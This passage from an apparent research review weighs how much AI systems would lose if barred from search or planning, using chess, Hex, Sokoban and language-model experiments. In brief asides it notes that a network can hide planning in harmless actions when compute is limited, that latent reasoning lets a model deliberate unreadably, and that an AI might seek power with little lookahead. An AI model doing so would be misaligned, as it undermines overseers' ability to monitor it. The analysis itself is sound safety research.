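Seeing one more gust ahead cuts the excess cost by a factor of almost seven. The excess per step doesn't depend on the flight's length, but the total grows with it. Keeping the total the same on a flight 1,000 times as long requires seeing only about four more gusts ahead. In this example, the necessary lookahead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

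The example works because the drone can undo any displacement, is penalized for errors as they occur, and has no limit on future corrections. Its controller also has an accurate model of how the drone moves and of the penalty for being off the line at the end of the window. Control theorists have proved similar exponential bounds for systems with many variables, under similar conditions. Without those conditions, planning over a short window can fail badly. If the drone has one battery for the whole flight, a strong correction now may leave it without power later. If there is a cliff beside the line, a gust can push the drone into it and end the flight.

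Long projects usually contain both kinds of decision. A programmer can reverse most edits in seconds, but choosing a database may commit a team for years. The penalty could therefore grow with length even if a typical decision in a long task needs no deeper lookahead than one in a short task. Suppose one decision in 200 needs deep lookahead, and getting it wrong ruins the task. A task with ten decisions has about a 5% chance of containing at least one of these, and a task with 200 has about a 63% chance. The risk from deep decisions would then accumulate over many steps, as it does with small errors, but a ban on search would specifically affect the deep decisions. The game and drone results don't show how common such decisions are in real work, so that would have to be measured.

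### Long goals require an accurate model

The strongest formal evidence linking long goals to a network's internals is a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025). In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that an agent can't pursue many different multi-step goals without learning how its environment works. They call this knowledge a world model and define it as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability that a given action in one state leads to some other state.

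The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that never change, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the complete state and doesn't act at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

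An agent is competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. For *n* greater than 1, Richens and colleagues show that the agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct each transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action works half the time and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The error is then at most 0.24 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must know a lot if its goals are deep enough, because the bound shrinks towards zero as *n* grows for any *δ* below 1.

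The effect of depth is clearest for rare events. For a mishap with a probability of 1%, the bound at a depth of 101 is about 1.5 percentage points, so a competent agent could act as if the mishap never happens. At a depth of 10,001, the bound is about 0.15 points, and the agent must account for the mishap.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot might face a door that opens on only some pushes. It can aim for the door to open on more than six of its next ten pushes or on at most six, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot picks the more likely one. By varying the threshold, an observer can find where the robot switches goals, which reveals roughly how often it expects the door to open. More pushes make the estimate more precise, much as more tosses give a better estimate of a coin's bias.

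Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption, but the average error of the reconstructed model still fell in proportion to 1/√*n*. A second theorem covers agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model.

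These results support the claim that long tasks demand more of a network than short ones. But "depth" in the theorem means the number of sub-goals, not how far ahead the network looks. The robot at the door can choose correctly by comparing the threshold with a single probability, whether the goal involves ten pushes or a thousand. It needs more accurate knowledge for the longer goal, but it doesn't have to search a larger tree of possibilities.

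### Why a predictive model is not yet a search

The theorem establishes that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to rebuild a model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Similarly, if every junction in a country had a signpost for every town, a surveyor could reconstruct much of the road network by copying down the signs, but a traveller could reach any town just by following them, without having a map or comparing routes.

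Containing a world model is different from searching with it, but the term "world model" makes this easy to miss. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for learned simulators, video generators and several other things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim that agents contain world models to the more realistic case where they see only part of their surroundings, but the distinction still holds there.

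A network without search could therefore, in principle, contain as much information about the world as one with search. The penalty would depend on how well it could use that information, and the type of goal affects this. In an environment with 20 states, 400 signs cover every combination of a current state and a destination. A list of ten destinations makes the task ten times as long but requires no search or additional signs, because the traveller just follows the signs to each destination in turn.

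It's different if the traveller must choose at the start whichever of two such lists has the better chance of success. There are more than 10<sup>25</sup> possible pairs of ten-destination lists, far too many to store an answer for each. A traveller without a simple rule would have to estimate both chances on the spot and compare them, which is a small internal search. The toy model's point about variety applies here too, but now it depends on length, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of stages. A ban on search does much more harm in a long task that requires an early choice between competing plans than in one that only has many stages.

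### When the future is too unpredictable to plan

Looking further ahead helps only if the system can predict what will happen that far out. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that it often can't. They accept for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass humans in many fields, but they think its advantage will be largest in work whose results people can judge soon afterwards, and smaller in strategy that plays out over years.

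Their main claim is that better information processing has diminishing returns at longer horizons. Over short horizons, simple methods predict nearly as well as sophisticated ones. At intermediate horizons, sophisticated methods do much better. Further out, small uncertainties have grown so much that no method beats a simple baseline. Their main example is weather forecasting, where computer-intensive simulation is most useful days to weeks ahead.

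If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring today's conditions ten times more precisely extends the useful forecast by just over three days. Each further tenfold improvement adds only the same amount, so a 1,000-fold improvement extends the forecast by about ten days.

If strategy works this way, the penalty from a ban on planning would first rise with the horizon of a task and then fall. A system that searches would outperform one that doesn't at intermediate horizons, but beyond them it would spend its effort comparing futures it can't foresee. This reason for shallow lookahead differs from the one in the drone example, where distant gusts hardly matter because the drone can correct its position later. In the case Barak and Edelman describe, distant events may matter enormously, but nobody can predict them well enough to act on them now.

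Barak and Edelman illustrate the argument with two ways of using AI to run a company. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and makes suggestions, and a human leader decides. The adviser explains each suggestion in terms of something people can measure, such as the market share gained by selling a product at a loss. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a long-term strategy that has no short explanation. Like a queen sacrifice in chess, the strategy might make sense only in light of an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, so the company would have to trust it until the benefits arrived. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in the real world, which is much less predictable than a chessboard. They also doubt that boards would trust a system whose decisions they couldn't evaluate.

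For this reason, they think the important contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans assisted by short-term AI. Humans might lose badly on their own, but they might be able to compete with short-term AIs working for them as engineers, analysts and security experts. If so, a society could restrict itself to short-term AI and lose little.

Barak and Edelman's restriction to short-term goals still allows search, however. They count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification as short-term goals, so a chess program that searches millions of positions would be a short-term AI in their sense. Most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons would also count, since they take hours and have results that can be checked straight away. The essay therefore gives little reason to expect the penalty for banning search to level off between one-hour and one-week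 tasks. At most, it suggests that the penalty levels off for tasks longer than a week.

Barak and Edelman also argue that training would struggle to produce good long-term planners if every step of a task carries some risk of reaching a dead end, because the chance of ever receiving a useful reward would fall exponentially with the number of steps. A ban would then give up less. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and similarly simple settings. METR's time horizons have grown rapidly since then, so this obstacle hasn't stopped AI from getting much better at tasks of several hours, although it may still matter for plans that take years to test.

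### Replies to Barak and Edelman

In a comment on the essay, Vanessa Kosoy objected to its appeal to chaos. The influence of a chaotic system's starting point fades when the system can only move within fixed limits, as the weather does. Resources and technology can keep accumulating, and humanity is nowhere near any physical limit on them. Economic growth has continued for a long time without settling into a steady state. An early advantage can therefore persist and grow, even if the details of the future remain unpredictable.

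Barak answered that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple baseline captures, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. He argued that simple strategies should win because complicated ones are more sensitive to noise. Kosoy found this unconvincing without a more rigorous statement. She pointed out that slow and fast processes happen at the same time and influence each other, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work backwards to what it should do now.

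Compound growth supports part of Kosoy's position and part of Barak's. If two investors start with the same amount, and one earns 6% a year while the other earns 5%, the first has about 60% more after 50 years. Neither has to predict any particular year. Kosoy is right that long-run results can differ greatly in an unpredictable world. But the better investor may just have a better rule, which would fit Barak's view that simple strategies do well. Another commenter noted that an AI unable to foresee the future could follow a general policy of gathering resources and power, which are useful for almost any long-term goal. That policy would be dangerous even though it would require hardly any lookahead.

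Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined decisions. But he suggested that most planning is itself "short-horizon behavior applied to long-horizon questions". A team can draw up a ten-year plan in an afternoon by comparing a few broad options, and the plan may contain only five or six stages. The number of steps a planner must look ahead depends on how large it makes each step. Kosoy's method of starting from the slow processes relies on the same fact.

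This weakens the link between length and lookahead depth, but it doesn't help a network that can't search. A ban on search would stop the network from spending an afternoon comparing a few broad options. This could significantly hurt performance on a ten-year project even if nobody looks more than six stages ahead. A limit on how far into the future an AI's *goals* extend might hurt performance much less, since the AI could still do the afternoon's planning as a short task for someone else.

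Other commenters challenged the comparison between the two kinds of company. One noted that a chief executive can read perhaps 1,000 pages a day, while an AI could take in millions of times more, including every customer's detailed records. If a human leader relies on summaries from short-term AI systems, the leader's reading speed limits the company. But if those systems effectively settle every decision among themselves, the company has combined them into a long-term planner. Barak and Edelman would presumably reply that the extra information helps mainly with decisions whose results arrive soon.

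Several replies stressed that a small advantage can be decisive. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may win a battle because of it, and a trader with slightly better predictions can make a fortune. One commenter suggested that even if long-term AI were worth only as much as a 50% increase in computing power, almost everyone might still choose it. Diminishing returns limit how much better the long-term planner can be, but a small lead may be enough in a contest with a single winner.

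Barak and Edelman also cited Swedish army entrance tests, in which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They argued that if long-term strategy rewarded raw cognitive ability, leaders should come from the very top of the distribution. Christiano called this the weakest point of the essay, because experience and other abilities also matter and companies don't select their leaders perfectly. Another commenter explained that if a job requires intelligence, charisma and luck together, the people who get it will rarely be extreme in any one of them, even if more intelligence always helps. Edelman conceded that this might be the essay's weakest point, and said that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning was very hard to find.

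A commenter on Barak's blog objected to the division between short-term and long-term work, noting that engineers and scientists also depend on long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. A good software engineer chooses an architecture early, with later needs in mind. If such decisions are common in paid technical work, deep lookahead would matter at much shorter horizons than those at which Barak and Edelman expect unpredictability to dominate.

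## What happens in games and simulated worlds when search is removed?

Many game programs combine a neural network with hand-written search code. Researchers can switch off that code and measure how much worse the program plays, which makes games the cleanest test of what search adds. But this removes only the search outside the network, so the network keeps any ability to look ahead that it learned during training.

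### Chess with and without tree search

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero, its open-source counterpart, choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Each program has a network that takes a position and produces a probability for each move, called the policy, and an estimate of who will win, called the value. The search follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its estimate of every move that led there. It then starts again, favouring moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried. After a few hundred rounds, the program plays the move it has explored most.

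In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues compared three versions of each chess program. The first plays the move with the highest policy probability. The second evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one. The third runs 400 rounds of tree search. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict how good each move is, using evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search.

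| Program | Elo rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |

Without search, AlphaZero loses 693 Elo points and Leela loses 566. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. Against each program's full version, AlphaZero without search would therefore score about 2%, and Leela about 4%.

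The value-only versions still do a little planning, because ordinary code compares all the legal moves one step ahead. In both programs, this single step recovers about two thirds of the lost puzzle accuracy but less than a third of the lost rating. Length may explain the difference, since a puzzle takes a few correct moves and a game takes dozens. Leela's value-only version solves nearly as many puzzles as the full program, but its rating implies it would score only 7% in games against the full program. This resembles how small errors add up over a long task, but the comparison is rough because a game also has an opponent who can exploit every mistake.

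The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorization, because almost every game reaches positions that the network has never seen. But the network had learned from 15.3 billion move evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching, which would have taken a single copy of the engine about 24 years. The experiment therefore shows how much of a search's results a network can absorb in training, but not how well a network would play if developers had to do without search in training too.

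The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same score, so it might begin one winning plan and switch to another on the next move. Ruoss and colleagues note that small chances of a mistake accumulate as the game gets longer. In their games on Lichess, they let Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, choose among the top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win, so some of the transformer's endgames relied on search.

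Better networks can narrow the gap. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) gave their transformer a better way to represent how squares relate. Choosing moves by policy alone, it matched the puzzle accuracy of Ruoss's transformer and slightly exceeded its rating, with about one thirtieth of the computation. But the strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a scale that isn't comparable with Lichess ratings.

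### Long checkmates and fortresses

Puzzles with a known solution length test more directly whether the loss grows with lookahead depth. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested a recent Leela network without search on positions where one side can force checkmate. The network solved 99.6% of puzzles that needed one move by the winning side, 97.0% of those that needed two, 89.0% of those that needed three, 77.6% of those that needed four and 70.7% of those that needed five.

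A constant error rate per move can't explain this decline. If the network got 99.6% of moves right regardless of the length of the mate, it would still complete 98% of the five-move solutions. The longer puzzles must be harder in some other way, and the need to look further ahead is an obvious candidate. Lin and colleagues didn't run the same puzzles with search, so these figures don't directly measure the penalty for removing it. But Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles in Ruoss's more general set, even with only 50 milliseconds for each legal move, so search could probably solve most of the 29% of five-move puzzles that the network missed.

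The network sometimes misses very short solutions too. In one position, it assigned a probability of 28.8% to a move that gave immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a different move. Lin and colleagues traced the error to the network overestimating the importance of a defensive pawn. Code that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have found the win.

Search can also miss very distant consequences. A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side can never break down. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela built one against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated the position a near-certain win, and its evaluation stayed far too high for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers' network, without any search, gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3%.

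They chose this example to illustrate their network's strengths, so it doesn't show how common such positions are. But it does show that search doesn't always have an advantage when the outcome is distant. A five-move checkmate depends on an exact sequence, and changing one move can ruin it, whereas a fortress depends on a general pattern that a network can learn to recognize, just as a player of the counter game can learn to leave multiples of four. A ban on search would hurt performance most on long tasks that, like the checkmate, depend on an exact sequence.

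### How much training replaces a search?

If a network can learn to do some of what search does, developers could make up for a ban on search by training longer. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the 9×9 board, he then varied the size of the search during play from 1 to 512 positions.

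Ten times as much computing power in training made up for about 15 times less in search. This continued until the search examined only a single position, which amounts to no search at all. If *S* is the number of positions in the original search, the extra training needed to do without it is a factor of about

$$10^{\log_{15} S} \approx S^{0.85}$$

Replacing a search of 64 positions therefore takes about 34 times as much training, and replacing a search of 512 takes about 200 times as much. But a developer does this training only once, while a search uses computing power on every move of every game.

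Jones measured the exchange rate on only one board size, so we don't know whether it gets worse in larger and longer games, though his other results give some indirect evidence. With search fixed at 64 positions on every board, the computing power needed to train a perfect player rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, or about 118,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9. More training was therefore enough to handle the larger boards without a larger search.

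If the exchange rate is the same on every board, whether the penalty grows with board size would again depend on the unit. Dropping the 64-position search would always multiply the training compute by 34, but the amount of extra compute would rise sevenfold with each step in board size.

The exchange rate may not stay the same, though. Jones points to the same asymmetry as in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues: a search serves only the current position, while training has to cover them all. A larger board allows many more positions, so replacing a search with training may take more compute. Jones's networks also learned from games played with tree search, so the extra training included more search. The exchange rate therefore applies only to a ban on search when a system is in use. Making up for a ban during training could take much more compute.

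### When search makes an agent worse

Chess and Hex programs know the rules exactly, but in other environments an agent must learn to predict what its actions will do before it can plan. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that search can hurt performance even when these predictions are accurate, although researchers have often blamed inaccurate predictions when planning fails to help.

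They begin with a simple case in which the predictions are perfect. An agent moves along a chain of states towards a reward, with ten actions available at each step. One action moves it forward, and the other nine trap it forever. The agent searches by imagining 1,000 random sequences of actions and choosing the best. With *A* actions, *n* steps and *m* sequences, its chance of finding at least one sequence that avoids the trap is

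$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

This is about 63% for sequences of three steps, but only one in ten million for sequences of ten. Looking further ahead therefore makes a random search useless in this environment. A network with accurate value estimates would always avoid the trap, whatever the length, by taking the action with the highest estimate.

Chang and colleagues then compared two agents that learn to control simulated robots. TD-MPC2 uses receding-horizon control, like the drone in the earlier example. Before every action, it simulates many sequences of three actions and scores each by the predicted rewards plus an estimate of the final state's value. MR.Q also learns to predict the effects of its actions, but only to improve its internal representation of the environment, and it acts without search.

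Search helped TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 tasks. Adding the same search to MR.Q made it worse on 16 of the 17, even though the two agents' predictions were similarly accurate.

Chang and colleagues attribute the damage to inflated value estimates. An agent that searches gathers experience from the actions its search selects. But its value estimates are still calculated as if it will follow its ordinary policy, because running a search for every training example would take too much computation. The agent therefore has to estimate the value of actions it has rarely tried, and some of these estimates are much too high. Because search picks the actions with the highest estimated values, it tends to select the overestimated ones.

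Their remedy is to train ten separate value estimates and always use the lowest. An action then looks good only if all ten estimates agree that it is. With this change and a few smaller adjustments, they turned MR.Q into a new agent called MRS.Q:

| Set of tasks | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with search added | MRS.Q, search with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
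| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Higher scores are better, but the Gym scores use a different scale from the others. Search with the remedy brought little or no benefit on the first two sets and nearly doubled the score on the last, where the agent controls a humanoid body with hands. The benefit seems to depend on how complicated the body is. The search covers three steps in every case, so deeper lookahead can't explain the benefit. The short search also fits Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that one step of lookahead was enough in most of the environments they studied. Some of the improvement may come from the ten value estimates themselves, so the gain in the last column is probably larger than what search alone adds.

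In the same study, removing search from TD-MPC2 made it worse on most tasks, but MR.Q, which never searches, outscored the complete TD-MPC2 on three of the four sets. Removing search from a system designed around it can therefore exaggerate the penalty, because developers who were banned from using search would design a different system. The large rating losses of AlphaZero and Leela without search may be exaggerated for the same reason.

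### A network that learned to plan by itself

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck and the puzzle is lost. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The system contained no search code, and the training rewarded only progress in the puzzle. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries information in its internal state from one step to the next.

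This let the researchers give the network more time. They showed it the opening position repeatedly without carrying out the moves it chose, and called each repetition a thinking step. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, but success declined slightly with more than 16. The separate Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also solved more medium and hard levels with up to five thinking steps.

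The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the work, reports that levels needing more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. The number of thinking steps a level needed had little to do with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it, so a level that is hard for a conventional search isn't necessarily hard for this network.

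On levels that the network could solve only with extra thinking time, its usual mistake was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes. With six thinking steps, it placed the first three boxes later and the last one sooner. Solution length matters here because an early push is irreversible and its consequences appear much later. The same combination made short planning windows dangerous in the drone example.

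The network also gained time to plan without help. It often walked in circles before touching a box, even though every move carried a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changed about 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and that giving it six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. Versions trained with the option to stand still at a lower penalty replaced many of the circles with waiting. If a developer limits how long a network may compute before each action, the network might therefore spread its planning over several harmless actions instead.

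For comparison, the researchers trained a non-recurrent network, which has to work out its plan from scratch at every step. It solved 97.9% of ordinary levels and 59.4% of medium ones, against 99.3% and 76.6% for the recurrent network. The gap grows from 1.4 to 17.2 percentage points as the levels get harder, but the ratio of the non-recurrent network's failure rate to the recurrent network's falls from 3 to 1.7. Neither measure shows the effect of forbidding planning, because the non-recurrent network also represents its future moves many steps ahead.

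### How the Sokoban network makes its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the recurrent network's internals to find out how it plans. The network's internal state has 96 channels, each a grid that matches the maze. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the numbers represent where the boxes and the player will move. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

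The network builds its plan by first marking possible moves next to the boxes and the targets. It then extends these marks square by square, forwards from each box and backwards from each target, until the two paths meet. Walls produce negative numbers that travel back along a path and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two directions are marked on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

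To test whether the network depends on its path channels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the network's other 37 channels. The researchers found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately.

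It's less clear whether this counts as internal search. In 2024, the team concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't generate several complete plans and compare their values. The 2025 paper describes a process that proposes paths, discards blocked ones and chooses between competing ones, and it calls the network a mesa-optimizer. However, the numbers in the path channels don't measure how good a plan is in the usual sense. The network tends to prefer shorter routes only because their two ends meet sooner. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, refers to "sort of a value function". If search is defined as requiring complete alternatives and an explicit score for each, an inspection might find no internal search in the network, even though it clearly plans.

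The mechanism also shows how a network can fail on long tasks for reasons unrelated to how many alternatives it can compare. The 2024 team adapted the network to larger mazes and tested it on long zigzag corridors, where the route is obvious but has many turns. It solved every one up to 15×15 squares and none from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend a path 1.4 times as strong, and the network solved a 40×40 level. The original connections had apparently been too weak to keep a long path stable.

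None of these experiments measures how much performance a network would lose if it were barred from searching internally. Erasing the path channels may overstate the loss, because the network had come to depend on them, whereas one trained without the ability to plan might have developed better heuristics. Switching off tree search can understate the loss, because the network may still plan internally. Leela's network represents moves several steps ahead even without tree search, so the 566 points it loses don't include what it would lose if it couldn't look ahead internally either.

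## What do language models lose when they cannot deliberate?

Researchers usually estimate how much deliberation helps a language model by stopping it from writing out its reasoning. Any search inside the network continues, as it does when someone switches off tree search in a chess program, so the drop in score can understate the effect of removing planning. It can also overstate that effect, because the model uses written reasoning to do arithmetic, recall facts and keep track of intermediate results as well as to plan.

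### How much can happen in a single pass?

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, including that layer's results for earlier parts of the text. Results never move back down the stack, so a conclusion that forms in the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass.

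Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count the elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, in the longest chain where each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding 1,024 numbers takes a chain of only ten additions, because a network can split them into pairs and add all the pairs at once, then do the same with the sums, and so on. Scrambling a string with SHA-256 a thousand times in a row has no known shortcut of this kind, since each round needs the previous round's output.

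In Google's Gemma 3 models, a single pass allows a chain of at most 4,490 operations in the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 in the version with 27 billion. The larger version has 27 times as many parameters, but its chain is only 2.6 times as long. Doubling the length of the text it reads adds 20 operations. But each token it writes allows another full pass, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning raise the limit to more than 11 million operations.

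Planning seems to need long chains of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result on Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions under uncertainty. It shows that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can't solve these planning problems in general. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. But the theorem only describes how difficulty grows with problem size. It doesn't give the size at which a particular network would fail, or show that ordinary office decisions are close to that size.

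The limit also applies to each pass, not to the whole task. An agent that never writes reasoning still runs at least one pass for every action, and it sees the results of its earlier actions. A five-minute task with one hard decision might therefore exceed the limit even though a week of easy decisions could stay within it. Limited depth restricts lookahead more directly than it restricts task length.

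Depth has changed little as models have improved. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different counting rules, under which a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a text of *S* tokens has a depth of roughly

$$L\,(4\log_2 d + \log_2 S + 17)$$

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 5,160. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, but doubling the width adds less than 5%. They found that depth has grown slowly in models with public weights, and that none of those that reason in writing has a depth above 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

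New designs could let language models deliberate without writing out their reasoning. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes anything, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal states back into itself in place of words. A thousand such hidden steps would make the chain of sequential computation a thousand times as long. Forbidding written reasoning might then barely reduce the model's performance, but the model could deliberate at length where nobody can read it.

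### Carrying out a plan without making one

One experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* removes planning from the task. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The list of words was the plan and the dictionary held all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

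The researchers first supplied one word per turn and told the models to answer directly. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be correct after 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that probability would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed correct for more turns than smaller ones, although the task didn't require more knowledge or a better plan. The models could look up a number and add two numbers almost perfectly when each operation was tested separately, but they had difficulty combining the operations while maintaining the total.

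The researchers then gave the models many words in a single turn and searched for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. "Thinking" models are trained to reason at length in writing before they answer:

| Model | Written reasoning | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | Fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | More than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
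| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

R1 is the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, so the two are the closest comparison, although R1 also had additional training. R1's horizon is at least 25 times as long as V3's. The two would hardly differ on a list of one word, but only R1 would usually succeed on a list of 100. The argument about planning predicts this same pattern, yet this task requires no planning.

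### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

In the version with one word per turn, models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Some models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even with a flawless record, which suggests that the length of the text itself reduces accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this problem. But even the largest models that answered directly made more errors as the share of wrong answers in the record increased.

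The researchers call this self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The effect may also occur in more realistic work. The researchers read another team's collection of failed agent runs and judged that something similar happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. They warn that these judgements are subjective.

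Thinking versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Gemma 3 models told to reason step by step still got worse, so writing out the reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The Qwen3 models had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers over likely continuations, and the software deleted their earlier reasoning from the record after each turn.

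Self-conditioning can make a ban's effect grow with task length. If a model that answers directly makes more errors the longer it works, while a thinking model's error rate stays flat, the ratio between their error rates rises during the task. A constant-hazard model does not capture this rise. But developers may be able to prevent much of the damage without allowing deliberation. When the researchers showed a model only its most recent turns, it lasted considerably longer. This works for a running total, where the last answer contains everything the model needs, but it would be riskier in a software project where an early decision still matters weeks later.

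### Is the loss about planning or about calculation?

The adding task offers no alternatives to compare, so models that cannot deliberate lose only the chance to calculate in sequence and store intermediate results. A model that was allowed to write down its working but forbidden to list and compare options could still keep a running total. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on this task therefore shouldn't be attributed to forgoing planning.

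The extra computation doesn't help much unless it happens in sequence. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B answer directly many times and took the most common answer, using as many tokens in total as step-by-step reasoning would have. This helped only slightly. A long sum is just as difficult on each independent attempt, whereas written steps let the model start each calculation from the result of the last.

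But limited depth doesn't fully explain the failures. The researchers point out that a transformer could in principle add a long list of numbers in parallel within one pass. The models hadn't learned to do this reliably, and further training might narrow the gap. For a more sequential test, the researchers had the models multiply two-by-two matrices instead of adding numbers. Even the largest models couldn't multiply two matrices without written reasoning, but they could handle much longer chains with it. The plan was again given in advance, so the experiment supports the case for sequential computation but doesn't show whether planning helps.

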